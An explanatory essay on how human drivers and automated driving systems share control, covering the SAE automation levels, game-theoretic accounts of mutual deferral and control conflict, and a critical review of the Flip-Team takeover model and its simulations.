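# Human and automated drivers that share a vehicle: who drives, who defers and who holds authority

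## What it means to drive, to defer and to hold authority

In many cars now on sale, a human and an automated system can each drive or leave the driving to the other. The automated system is the hardware and software that can steer, brake or accelerate without human input. The human still has a working steering wheel and pedals. So it is no longer obvious who is driving at a given moment, or whose choice prevails when the two differ.

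Researchers often describe a human and an automated driver that share a vehicle as a team. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have their own roles and responsibilities. A machine can belong to a team if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the other members. In an aircraft, one member may fly while another navigates, and the one who flies may also be in command. But the committee treats who commands whom as a separate question from whether a team exists, so calling a car's two possible drivers a team does not settle which of them has authority.

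### Ability, control, authority and responsibility

New UN rules from January 2026 allow hands-free assistance systems to begin a lane change or an overtaking manoeuvre themselves, according to Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), a Hungarian news report. On a motorway, such a system might detect a slow lorry ahead and start to pull out while the driver, hands in lap and eyes on the road, sees in the mirror that a faster car is coming up in the next lane.

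Ability is having the means and skill to perceive what is going on, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time. The driver has noticed the faster car, and the system's sensors may not have, but the driver still needs time to reach the wheel. The ability of either the driver or the system can therefore change from one second to the next.

Control means acting on steering, braking or acceleration at a given moment. During the lane change, the system has control and the driver does not, but the driver still has some authority. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), vehicle engineers' standard vocabulary for automated driving, advises against loose phrases such as "the driver has control", partly because "does not have control" can suggest that the human has lost all authority.

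Authority is being entitled, by design or by rule, to take control, keep it or give it up. Both parties can have some authority, as when the system may start a manoeuvre and the driver may cancel it. The authority to steer is also separate from the authority to change who steers. HAVEit, an EU research project that built prototype automated cars and trucks around 2011, gave its system plenty of authority to steer but little to change who steers. In normal driving, the system could suggest a switch between modes, but only the driver could make it. The system could force a switch in specified cases, such as an emergency or when the driver was drowsy.

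Responsibility means being answerable, morally or legally, for what the vehicle does. Vezess reports that if the lane change causes a crash or a traffic offence, the driver bears the consequences, even though the system started the manoeuvre. People assign responsibility beforehand to motivate care and judge it afterwards, and a driver's own sense of responsibility may differ from both.

A design principle from research on cooperative vehicles holds that the four should match. It amounts to an ordering:

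responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A party should have authority only over what it can handle and responsibility only for what it is allowed to influence. Whoever has control should have both the ability and the authority to exercise it, and those with more control should carry more of the responsibility. A machine's share of the responsibility falls on the people and companies behind it. A car in which the system does all the driving but the human keeps all the responsibility would violate these principles most plainly.

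The motorway driver is close to that position. The ordering holds in principle, because the driver is responsible for everything, may override everything and knows how to drive. But ability in practice depends on attention. Vezess cites safety researchers who warn that drivers pay less attention as the system does more, and who doubt that anyone can resume driving instantly after a long period of passive watching. If they are right, ability drops during the journey while authority and responsibility stay the same. Designers sometimes knowingly accept a mismatch. In an emergency, the HAVEit system took over because the human could not react in time, but the human could still take back the driving because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the system.

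### What deferral is

To defer is to leave a driving decision or action to the other party while still being able to act. For example, a driver defers when they see brake lights ahead and have a foot near the pedal, but wait for the system to slow the car. Deferral may last only a second or two.

Delegation happens earlier than deferral. A driver delegates speed control by pressing a button, and that assignment stands until somebody changes it. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes this arrangement as one in which the human delegates tasks, supervises the automation and occasionally resumes manual control. A driver who delegates speed control but still brakes at the first sign of trouble has delegated without deferring. It is also possible to defer without delegating, as when a driver who has switched nothing on sees a hazard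 and counts on the automatic emergency brake.

Disengagement means switching the system off. It ends the system's control, and with it any chance of deferring to that system.

Inattention is harder to distinguish from deferring. A driver reading a message has not left the braking to the system, because the driver does not know that braking is needed. SAE International makes a related distinction between monitoring and being receptive. A person can be receptive to a fire alarm, for example, without watching it. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, has to monitor the road and may not just wait for an alert. Someone who stops watching is still the driver and still has a driver's duties.

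A driver who is deferring to the car can look the same from the outside as one who is not paying attention. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) models a car whose computer first judges whether the traffic is unsafe and then checks whether the driver is braking. The computer would register no action from either a driver who is waiting for the system or one who is daydreaming.

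In their model, the machine can also defer to the driver. If the computer classifies the traffic as unsafe but detects that the driver is already responding properly, it does not intervene. In another version, it sounds a warning and leaves the braking to the driver. Neither version requires the machine to have anything like trust in the driver, because an engineer has written the condition under which the software holds back from an action it could perform.

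### Sharing control and trading it

The standard distinction between sharing and trading control comes from work on remotely operated undersea machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) said that a human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

With cruise control, the driver and the system trade control of the speed, so only one of them sets it at a time. With shared steering, the system applies a gentle turning force to the steering wheel. The driver feels this force through the hands and can go along with it or push against it, so the wheel's final angle depends on both the driver and the system. Engineers call this haptic shared control because the two interact through touch.

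A driver and a car's automation can share control of one task while trading control of another. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver who uses shared steering and adaptive cruise control together, so that steering is shared and speed is traded. If an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot replaces the cruise control, both are shared. If the driver has no help with speed, steering is shared and speed is manual. The terms therefore describe a particular task, such as steering, and only loosely describe a whole car.

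De Winter and colleagues follow a strict definition of shared control, under which human and machine must act together on a task that either could, in the right conditions, perform alone. A lane-departure warning does not qualify because the human still makes the decision and does the steering. A computer that stabilises a military aircraft too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided does not qualify either, because the pilot could never do that part of the work. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control*, a robotics paper, uses "shared" to mean that human and machine command different directions of movement at the same time. By that usage, a driver who steers while cruise control holds the speed would be sharing control, whereas on the stricter definition the speed task is traded and the steering is manual.

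Trades of control can begin in different ways. In a handover, both parties take part in the transfer, as when the system asks and the driver takes the wheel. In an override, one party takes control, or cancels the other's input, without the other's consent. De Winter and colleagues still class automatic emergency braking as traded control, though it can override a driver. Whether designers should prefer sharing or trading control is still disputed, including among these three authors.

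### Who acts, who watches and who responds

SAE International's six levels are the best-known classification of automated driving. They cover the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the route.

| Level | Who steers and regulates speed? | Who watches the road? | Who must respond when the system reaches its limit? |
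|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | No sustained automation, so the human drives throughout |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, human does the other | Human | Human, at once |
| 2, partial automation | System | Human | Human, at once |
| 3, conditional automation | System, within set limits | System | Human, after a request |
| 4, high automation | System, within set limits | System | System |
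| 5, full automation | System, wherever a typical driver could cope | System | System |

The main change in the human's role comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver must watch throughout, because the system cannot recognise every event that calls for a response and may give no warning. At Level 3 the human may look away but must respond to a transition demand, which is a request to resume driving within a stated time. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after making the request.

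At Level 4 the system no longer needs the human as a fallback. Suppose the driver is asleep when the motorway ends. The car alerts the driver, and if nobody responds it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop in as safe a place as it can reach. Some Level 3 systems can do this in favourable conditions, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder, but they cannot guarantee it.

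An automation level applies to the feature in use, not the vehicle. The same car might offer Level 2 on the motorway, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 4 in a car park. The level also doesn't depend on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. The motorway feature in the example is hands-free but still Level 2, because the driver must supervise it.

Carmakers are also putting their effort into systems that drive while a human watches. S&P Global's industry analysis *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year and that observers expect Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS. High cost, weak demand and narrow operating conditions counted against the systems. Driverless taxis at Level 4 have carried passengers since 2020, but no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according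 to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*. For private cars, the human who watches while the system drives is therefore likely to remain an important case for some time.

### Why the levels do not settle who has the last word

SAE International defines the levels of driving automation by the role each party is expected to play under the system's design, regardless of what the parties actually do. The levels were never meant as a scale on which authority passes gradually from human to machine. The roles are technical rather than legal, and the SAE document imposes no requirements.

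It also leaves out some of the clearest cases of a machine overruling a person. Automatic emergency braking is outside the levels because it acts only for a moment. A Level 0 car, which by definition has no driving automation, can therefore still brake when its driver does not want it to.

Even where the levels cover authority, they allow more than one arrangement. A system at Levels 1 to 3 disengages immediately when the human asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it "may delay" doing so. SAE International gives the example of a car in a fast, tightly spaced convoy, which might keep driving until it has left the convoy because a human might not manage the small gaps safely. Another Level 4 car could disengage at once, and a third could have no steering wheel, so that its passengers could at most demand a stop.

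The ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 address authority more directly than the SAE levels, because they grade who decides. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the scale. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At the sixth, it gives the human a limited time to veto. At the seventh, it acts and then informs the human, and at the tenth it acts and ignores the human. In a lane change, one car might propose to pull out and wait for the driver to agree, while another pulls out unless the driver objects in time. Both are SAE Level 2, but if the driver doesn't respond, only the second car changes lanes.

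Gao and colleagues report that Ben Shneiderman regards a single scale from human to machine, like this one, as oversimplified and potentially dangerous, because on such a scale more automation must mean less human involvement. He proposes rating automation and human control separately. That seems right for cars, because a system can do nearly all the driving and still yield when the driver touches the brake.

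Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether the human should have final authority depends on context, since a driver may brake too late or steer towards a car they have not seen. Who should prevail in such a case is a question of design and policy that the vehicle's level of automation does not settle.

### Four joint states

At any moment each party is either acting on a given control or not, which leaves four possibilities.

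| | System acts | System does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Human acts** | Both act | Human drives |
| **Human does not act** | System drives | Neither acts |

The table applies to one control at a time. In the car with shared steering and cruise control, the human and the system both steer, while the system alone regulates speed.

When the driver and the system both act, the result may be what the designers intended, as with shared steering on a gentle bend. It becomes a control conflict when their aims are incompatible, as when the system steers left to pass a lorry and the driver, who has seen a faster car, steers right. Confusion over roles can also cause a conflict, if the driver believes the car is in manual mode while the software is still set to steer.

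In the opposite confusion, no one controls the speed, because the driver believes the system is handling it and the software is set to leave it to the driver. This may cause no trouble for a while on an empty, level road, but it matters when a car ahead brakes. If the driver sees the car brake and waits for the system to respond, the failure is mutual deferral, in which each party leaves a needed action to the other and neither performs it. If the driver was reading a message instead, the distance to the car ahead shrinks just as fast, but the human's part in the failure was inattention.

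## Two ways to miscoordinate: both defer or both drive

A driver and an automated system with the same aim can still fail to coordinate. Neither may brake, or they may steer against each other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why.

### One moment as a game

Suppose a car needs steering right now. Each party either drives or defers, without seeing the other's choice. The human decides, perhaps without thinking about it, and the system follows a rule that engineers wrote. The numbers below are invented. They represent the combined danger and effort of each outcome, which both parties are trying to keep low.

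| | Human drives | Human defers |
|---|---|---|
| **System drives** | 6 | 1 |
| **System defers** | 2 | 20 |

In this example the system is the slightly better driver, so the outcome is best when it drives alone. If both drive, they interfere with each other, and if both defer, the car has no driver.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices that neither party could improve on by changing only its own. This game has two in which each party makes a definite choice. When the system drives and the human defers, the cost is 1. It would rise to 6 if the human joined in and to 20 if the system stopped. When the human drives and the system defers, the cost is 2, and again either party would raise it by switching alone. So the team can be stuck with the worse arrangement even though both would prefer the other. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) notes more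 generally that games between players with identical interests may have many equilibria, with no guarantee that these are optimal.

The human cannot decide what to do from the equilibria alone, because the human drives in one and defers in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes the same difficulty for a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each should go to the second floor only if their partner is likely to go there, which depends on where the partner expects them to go, and so on without end.

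### If each party has to guess

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each party drives with some probability. Let *p* be the probability that the system drives. The human's expected costs are:

- driving: 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p*
- deferring: 1*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 − 19*p*

These two must be equal for a human who sometimes drives and sometimes defers, because if one were lower, the human would always choose that option. This gives *p* = 18/23, or about 78%. For the system, the same reasoning gives 1 + 5*q* = 20 − 18*q*, where *q* is the probability that the human drives, so *q* = 19/23, or about 83%.

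Neither party drives in 5/23 × 4/23 of cases, or 3.8%, and both drive in 18/23 × 19/23, or about 65%. In the remaining cases, less than a third of the total, exactly one party drives. The expected loss is 5.13, more than twice the loss from letting the human drive.

Control conflict is so common here because the penalty for mutual deferral is so high that each party often drives in case the other doesn't. Raising that penalty without settling who should drive makes control conflict more common. If the penalty were 100 instead of 20, both parties would defer in only 0.2% of cases, but both would drive in 91%.

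The calculation shows how badly two parties with the same aim can do when neither can tell which of them will act. Real drivers do not choose at random, and the percentages are not a forecast of accidents. The mixed equilibrium is also fragile, because if the human became slightly more likely to drive, the system would do better by always deferring.

If the human and the system had the same cost table in mind, both could aim for the outcome that costs 1. Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025), in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions*, note that talking beforehand can help players coordinate when one outcome is uniquely best, but can end in deadlock when several are tied for best. In a car, however, the two may disagree about the costs. Suppose that low sun dazzles the camera, so that letting the system drive alone would now cost 15. The human may notice the glare before the software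 registers a fault. The human then drives because the system seems unsafe, the system drives because it has detected no problem, and a control conflict results.

### Fixed roles

Designers can remove the guesswork by deciding in advance who acts and who adapts. Game theorists call these roles leader and follower. The leader chooses first, anticipating the follower's best response. In the invented game, the system drives and the human defers whichever of them leads. Each one's choice is the best response to the other's, and the cost is 1.

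In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) tested role assignment between two separate vehicles, so their study offers an analogy to a shared car rather than direct evidence about one. They used one-tenth-scale cars, with no human drivers, that approached an intersection on crossing paths. Each car's software compared possible accelerations by predicting the next 1.5 seconds, and penalised departures from the desired speed, hard acceleration and closeness to the other car. They ran each simulated case 100 times and then tried the software on physical cars, but do not say how many runs each physical case had.

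| Roles | What the physical cars did |
|---|---|
| No leader, identical starting positions | Both yielded and stayed stopped |
| No leader, one car closer to the intersection | The difference in position produced a passing order |
| One leader, one follower | The leader went first and the follower yielded |
| Two leaders | They collided |
| Two followers | Both yielded |

In the simulation with two leaders, one car had yielded. Kataria and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy sensors and small errors in each car's estimate of position and speed. But the simulated result was hardly safe either, since the centres of the two cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, less than the width of a one-tenth-scale car.

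The roles also affected how a car responded when the other car approached quickly and then braked. Only a leader went on to cross, while a follower or a car with no assigned role stayed stopped after yielding.

The analogy has two limits. Each model car had its own cost to minimise, so each leader had a reason to go first. Two leaders in the invented game would do no harm as long as they agreed on the costs, because both would let the system drive. They would clash only if each thought itself the better driver. The second limit is that the model cars were safe when both yielded because they stopped, whereas a moving car keeps going when both parties defer.

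Fixed roles can also put the wrong party in charge. If the system always drives, the team's loss is 15 when the sun dazzles the camera, even though it would have been 2 if the human had driven.

### Conventions

A convention can be more flexible than a fixed role because it can assign different roles in different situations. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) gives the example of two cars that meet head-on in a narrow street. Each driver can swerve left or right, and they cannot work out which to choose by reasoning alone, but a rule that everyone swerves right solves the problem.

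The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the best-known account of how such rules work, by the philosopher David Lewis. In his view, people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it and prefer to do so if others do. A different rule could have served instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

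A shared car might have the convention that the system steers until the driver turns the wheel. Engineers can impose this convention on the software, but the driver has to learn it. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), a survey of agents that share one measure of success, discusses both imposed and learned conventions. A learned convention can fail when the driver changes cars. If turning the wheel switched off the system's steering in the old car but only adds to it in the new one, the driver's habit will cause a control conflict.

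A convention also depends on both parties noticing that it applies. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) points out that traffic models usually assume road users are aware of one another, and that distraction or a blocked view breaks this assumption. Road users who notice each other can still get stuck. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian with the right of way starts to cross while a car is turning. Each stops for the other, and the pedestrian eventually walks round behind the car, an option that two parties in the same moving car don't have.

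### Signals that need an answer

When no fixed rule settles who drives, a signal that both parties can see may do so, as a traffic light does for drivers at a junction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on convention shows the advantage with two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each can expect a payoff of 2/3 if they randomise separately, but 3/2 if they both follow the same coin toss, because they then always end up at the same restaurant.

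A dashboard light could serve as the coin in a car, but only if the driver looks at it, so a designer might require the driver to acknowledge it, for example by gripping the wheel firmly. The grip confirms that the driver has noticed the request, but the driver may wonder whether the car has detected the grip. A second light can confirm that it has, but the software then has no evidence that the driver saw the second light.

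In theory this can go on for ever. The economist Ariel Rubinstein illustrated the problem with a game in which two friends choose between two branches of a restaurant. Only one of them knows where their favourite chef is working. Neither wants to go to the second branch alone, so the friend who knows e-mails the other whenever the chef is there. Their computers then confirm each message automatically, but any message has a small chance of getting lost. Rubinstein proved that however many confirmations arrive, both friends should go to the first branch, as if nobody had sent anything. A friend whose message gets no reply has to consider that it may never have arrived, and the same doubt arises at every step of the chain.

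Few people would behave like this. Lederman (2017) argues in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* that such models predict failure where coordinating would be rational. He would drop the assumption that the players have common knowledge of their own rationality. If he is right, a few acknowledgements can be enough in practice.

For a car, what the system does while an acknowledgement is missing probably matters more. If the system keeps driving until it detects the driver's grip and fails to detect it, both parties are driving, with a penalty of 6 in the invented game. If the system lets go as soon as it makes the request and the driver misses the request, nobody is driving, with a penalty of 20. A detected grip shows that the driver is holding the wheel, but not that the driver has seen the hazard.

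### When authority is missing, moving or mistaken

When roles, conventions or signals break down, it helps to ask who had authority at the time. Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff (2026) classify deadlocks this way in *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems*. They study sites where a central computer directs self-driving transport vehicles, so authority passes between software systems rather than between a person and a machine. The cases below adapt their three types of deadlock to driving.

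| State of authority | Remedy in logistics | A driving case |
|---|---|---|
| None assigned | Stop and ask for help before either party commits itself | Road works send traffic onto the hard shoulder. Neither the software nor the manual specifies who steers there, and the driver waits for the car to follow the cones. |
| In transition | Require the receiver to acknowledge the transfer | The system has asked the driver to take over and has stopped steering. The driver has heard the chime but has not yet gripped the wheel. |
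| Held on divergent models | Correct the mismatch, giving priority to sensors close to the scene | The system follows a lane that its map shows as open. The driver sees that it is closed and steers out of it. |

If nobody has assigned authority at the road works, either failure can happen. The driver and the system might both defer, or they might both steer.

Markaj and colleagues demonstrated the third type in a simulation. A central computer sent two vehicles to a transfer point that its outdated record listed as ready. The second vehicle committed after 12 seconds, and neither vehicle could finish its task. In another run, the first vehicle took over authority at 7 seconds because it was close enough to check the transfer point with its own sensors. The computer corrected its record and held the second vehicle back, and both vehicles completed their transfers. The simulation covered a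 single scenario, and the researchers set the thresholds for shifting authority by hand.

Some of the remedies do not carry over easily to the road. Stopping to ask for help may be reasonable in a freight yard but dangerous in a motorway lane. It is also not always clear whether the driver or the car has the better view of the scene. The driver may see a lane closure that is missing from the map, while the car's radar detects a vehicle in the driver's blind spot.

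### Whether drivers and cars really choose blindly

A natural objection to the two-by-two game is that the driver and the car do not choose at the same instant, unaware of what the other is doing. The driver can feel the car slow down, and the system can measure the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If either detects that the other is not acting, it can step in.

This is often true when there is plenty of time, and a model with a sequence of moves may then be more suitable. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) offers one such model, but it assumes that exactly one party has control at any moment, which rules out both failures.

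In the simple game, the two parties can choose at different times, as long as each has to choose before it can observe what the other has done. A short delay in observing the other's action can create this situation. If a car is approaching stopped traffic at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the driver waits one second to see whether the system will brake, the car travels 30 metres. The driver learns very little in that second, because a system that is about to brake feels the same as one that has not detected the queue. Delay can also cause a control conflict if both parties start to swerve before either can detect the other's movement.

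A driver with a false belief about who is controlling the car can misinterpret its behaviour even when they observe it clearly. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks cruise control is on may feel the car coasting and assume that the system is slowing it down.

Constant observation does not always help either. The model cars in Kataria and colleagues' experiment updated their estimates 100 times a second. When they started from identical positions without a leader, both still stopped and stayed there, because nothing favored either car going first.

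## When control should change hands: a takeover game

A two-by-two game describes a single moment, but over a whole journey the driver and the system may pass control back and forth many times. Each change takes effort and carries some risk, so a good rule for switching has to weigh these against what the team would gain from a different driver. Banik and Hovakimyan derive such a rule in Flip-Team, the model they published in August 2026.

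### A game that began with hackers

The model is based on work in computer security. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) devised *FlipIt*, a game of stealthy takeover, in response to attacks in which intruders steal whole cryptographic keys. Two players compete for a shared resource, such as a computer. Either can seize it at any time, with a penalty to their own score, but neither can tell who holds it until one of them moves.

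Banik and Bopardikar (2022), in *FlipDyn*, applied the idea to physical systems, whose condition keeps changing while the players compete for control. At each step, a defender and an adversary decide whether to spend energy on taking control. If both try at once, control stays where it was, so exactly one player always has it. The players have opposite goals. When control is valuable enough to justify the energy, each does best to act with some probability, because an adversary would exploit a defender who never acted, and a defender who always acted would waste energy when there was no attack. In a later version, *FlipDyn with Control* (2023), the players also choose how to steer the system once they have control.

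*Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) turns the opponents into partners by giving the human and the system the same objective. When both act at once, they agree to a transfer instead of cancelling each other out. The human can also try to take control without the system's agreement. Because partners have no reason to surprise each other, their best moves are definite rather than random. Flip-Team keeps these rules and adds an analysis of how reliable an override must be before it is worth attempting.

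### The rules

The model divides time into short steps. At each step it records which party has control and the vehicle's state, such as its direction and its distance from the centre of the lane. Each party then either requests a change of control or stays idle. "Idle" means only that a party does nothing to change who drives, so a party that has control keeps driving while idle.

| Who requests a change? | If the human has control | If the system has control |
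|---|---|---|
| Neither | Human keeps it | System keeps it |
| Human only | Human keeps it | Human gets it with probability *p*, otherwise system keeps it |
| System only | Human keeps it | System keeps it |
| Both | System gets it | Human gets it |

The system can therefore neither take nor give up control on its own. The human cannot give up control until the system is ready, but can try to override the system. An override succeeds with probability *p*, which accounts for slow interfaces and for software that arbitrates between the two. Flip-Team assumes the human has the right to override and does not examine whether they should.

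The human and the system both try to minimise the same total cost. Each step adds a cost that depends on the vehicle's state and on who is driving. This can include poor lane-keeping, energy use and the driver's effort. A request by the human adds a switching cost *h*, for example for the effort of turning attention back to the road, and a request by the system adds a switching cost *a*. These switching costs apply even if the request changes nothing, so a failed override still adds *h*.

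### The best move while the system drives

Let *D* be the expected future cost of leaving the system in control minus the expected future cost of human control. If *D* is positive, the human would do better from here on, before counting the cost of switching. Each option then has the following cost relative to leaving things as they are:

- **Both stay idle:** 0
- **Only the system makes a request:** *a*
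- **The human attempts an override:** *h* − *pD*
- **Both request a change, which is a handover:** *h* + *a* − *D*

A request by the system alone is never worthwhile, because it incurs *a* and achieves nothing. An override attempt always incurs *h* but saves *D* only if it succeeds. A handover is certain to save *D* but incurs both switching costs.

Comparing the other three options in pairs gives three thresholds. An override beats retaining system control when *D* is greater than *h*/*p*. A handover beats retaining system control when *D* is greater than *h* + *a*. A handover adds a penalty of *a* to that of an override but removes the risk that the attempt will fail, so it beats an override when *D* is greater than *a*/(1 − *p*).

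Banik and Hovakimyan's first worked example uses *h* = 0.35 and *a* = 0.2, which gives these rules:

| | Leave the system in control | Attempt an override | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.7 | *D* below 0.5 | *D* from 0.5 to 0.667 | *D* above 0.667 |
| *p* = 0.4 | *D* below 0.55 | Never | *D* above 0.55 |

Suppose *D* is 0.6. At *p* = 0.7, an override has a relative cost of 0.35 − 0.42 = −0.07 and a handover has a relative cost of −0.05, so the override is slightly better. At *p* = 0.4, the handover's relative cost is still −0.05, but the override's is 0.35 − 0.24 = 0.11, so the human should not try to take control alone, even though human control would be better.

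An override can be the best option only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), or about 0.636 in this example. At that value, all three thresholds meet at *D* = 0.55. Just above it, the range of *D* in which an override is best is so narrow that none of the simulated values fall within it. Banik and Hovakimyan found that overrides began at a *p* of about 0.68, and that at 0.9 an override was the best move in 32 of 40 steps.

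Many drivers expect a firm press on the brake to cancel the automation every time. In a car that works this way, *p* is close to 1, and the rule is approximately that the human should take over whenever *D* is greater than *h*. The system's agreement adds almost nothing because the override almost never fails.

### Why the current driver has an advantage

In this model, handing control from the human to the system always requires both parties, so it costs *h* + *a*. In the worked example, the system should take over only if its future cost is at least 0.55 lower than the human's. At *p* = 0.7, whoever is driving should therefore continue when *D* is between −0.55 and 0.5. Two identical cars in identical positions may need different drivers, depending on who was driving a moment earlier. This range also stops control from switching back and forth whenever one party becomes slightly better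 than the other.

Finding *D* requires working backwards from the last step. In the example, a single number describes the car's error. The human removes 9% of the error at each step and the system removes 6%, but the running cost is 1.2 under human control and 1.0 under system control. All costs are multiplied by the square of the error, so the size of the error doesn't affect the comparison.

At the last decision, *D* is −0.11, because too little time remains for the human's better steering to offset its higher running cost. Counting back from the end, *D* becomes positive at the sixth decision and first exceeds 0.5 at the eleventh. If designers have the planner look only a few steps ahead, it would therefore leave the system in control, while a planner that looks further would bring in the human.

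### A gap in the published rule

Under the theorem in Flip-Team, the team retains system control when *D* is below *h*/*p*, attempts an override when *D* is between *h*/*p* and *a*/(1 − *p*), and hands over otherwise. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), a companion paper, explains the three cases in the same way.

At *p* = 0.7, the theorem gives the right answer. At *p* = 0.4, following it keeps the system in control until *D* reaches 0.875, although a handover is already better for the team above 0.55. If *D* is 0.7, for example, following the theorem leaves the team 0.15 worse off than a handover would. The worked example reaches the range between 0.55 and 0.875 at the eleventh decision from the end, where *D* is 0.59.

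The proof compares handover with override, but not with retaining control. This gap is easy to fix because the model defines the best move as the one with the lowest cost. Designers who use the rule should compare the costs of all three options directly, especially when overrides are unreliable.

The missing comparison also hides a coordination problem. With *p* at 0.4 and *D* at 0.7, if both parties are idle, an override attempt by the human alone would raise the expected cost by 0.07, and a request by the system alone would raise it by 0.2. Both staying idle is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but so is the handover, which is better for both. The driver might wait for a chime while the software waits for the driver to reach for the wheel. This resembles mutual deferral, except that one of them is still driving the car. In the 2025 version, Banik and Hovakimyan did note that the idle equilibrium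 might be inferior.

Flip-Team avoids the problem by choosing the best pair of moves for the whole team. Banik and Hovakimyan point out that two parties with a common cost can be treated as a single planning problem. But a real driver and a real car have no common planner to tell them both when the moment has come, so they would still need a convention or a signal to reach the better equilibrium.

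### What the simulations found

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated car that had to return to the centre of a straight lane at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The simulation lasted three seconds, divided into 30 equal steps. Separate formulas represented the human and the system, and the human's formula corrected errors more aggressively. The probability of a successful override was 0.6.

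| Who drove | Worst-case cost | Reduction from system alone |
|---|---|---|
| System throughout | 270.19 | |
| Human throughout | 222.54 | 17.64% |
| Each in turn, at fixed intervals | 230.20 | 14.8% |
| Flip-Team, system driving at the start | 219.79 | 18.65% |
| Flip-Team, human driving at the start | 219.54 | 18.75% |

"Worst-case" here means the worst combination of starting position and direction for an error of a given size. It does not cover surprises, such as another car pulling out.

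When the system was driving at the start, Flip-Team cut the cost by 50.40. Letting the human drive throughout would have cut it by 47.65, or about 95% as much. Flip-Team improved on the human alone by only 1.2%. In this simulation, most of the improvement therefore came from using the better driver, and switching between drivers added little.

The simulation also provides almost no evidence about overrides. With Banik and Hovakimyan's switching costs, an override could be worthwhile only if *p* were at least 0.667. Since *p* was 0.6, every worthwhile transfer to the human was a handover, which always succeeds in the model.

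Both simulated drivers also steered poorly. The published settings imply that under either driver the car would swing from side to side about every two seconds, and that the swings would shrink by only about a third before the simulation ended. Tuning either driver's steering might matter more than deciding when to switch between them.

The companion paper tests overrides better, though with a simulated drone instead of a car. The drone had to descend to a target altitude, and an override was worth considering when *p* was at least 0.6. The researchers set *p* to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during most of the descent and 0.4 near the end. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost with Flip-Team was 40.5, which was 6% lower than with the simulated human alone (43.2) and 11% lower than with the system alone (45.6). The paper's conclusion claims reductions of 35% and 47%, which its results do not support.

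A simpler rule, which brought in the human whenever the drone's error exceeded a fixed limit, had the highest average cost (55.3). Banik and Hovakimyan blame unnecessary transfers of control, but this rule produced about half as many transfers as Flip-Team (0.92 against 1.8 per run). Failed attempts to transfer control may be a better explanation. The drone's error was usually largest at the start, when an override had only a 30% chance of success, and each failure would have added to the cost. If failed attempts are the cause, a car that relies on its driver whenever something goes wrong could do worse than one that never involves the driver.

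Flip Co-op includes a simulated road with a bend between two straights. Banik and Hovakimyan assigned driving a higher cost in the bend and raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.8 as the car approached it. In one scenario the system drove through the bend, and in another the human drove most of the way. They did not compare the total costs with those of a single driver, so the example shows how the method works but does not test whether it helps.

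No human took part in any of these simulations. Each simulated human steers as well just after taking over as after driving all along. The switching cost *h* can represent the effort of taking over, but it does not make the human's first few seconds of steering worse. Control passes by the next step, a tenth of a second later in the lane-keeping simulation. Real drivers may need far longer, particularly if they have been deferring for some time.

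### What the override probability means

The rule depends heavily on *p*, which the three papers interpret differently. In Flip-Team, it is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the companion paper, it is the human's propensity to override, which may fall with tiredness or trust in the system. Flip Co-op calls it the probability of human intent and suggests it would rise to 1 if the human and the system had exactly the same interests.

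The two meanings can give very different values of *p*. If a car's brake pedal always cancels the automation but the driver hardly ever presses it, *p* is 1 on the first meaning and close to 0 on the second.

The confusion matters when designers try to measure *p*. The companion paper proposes counting how often the human overrides the system when they have the opportunity. Suppose a driver overrides on 5 of 100 similar drives and succeeds each time. The method would estimate *p* at 0.05. With *h* = 0.35 and *a* = 0.2, the rule would then never recommend an override. But if the driver's attempts always succeed, the correct rule is to take over whenever *D* exceeds 0.35. The method would therefore underestimate *p* for a driver who rarely intervenes because the system rarely needs help.

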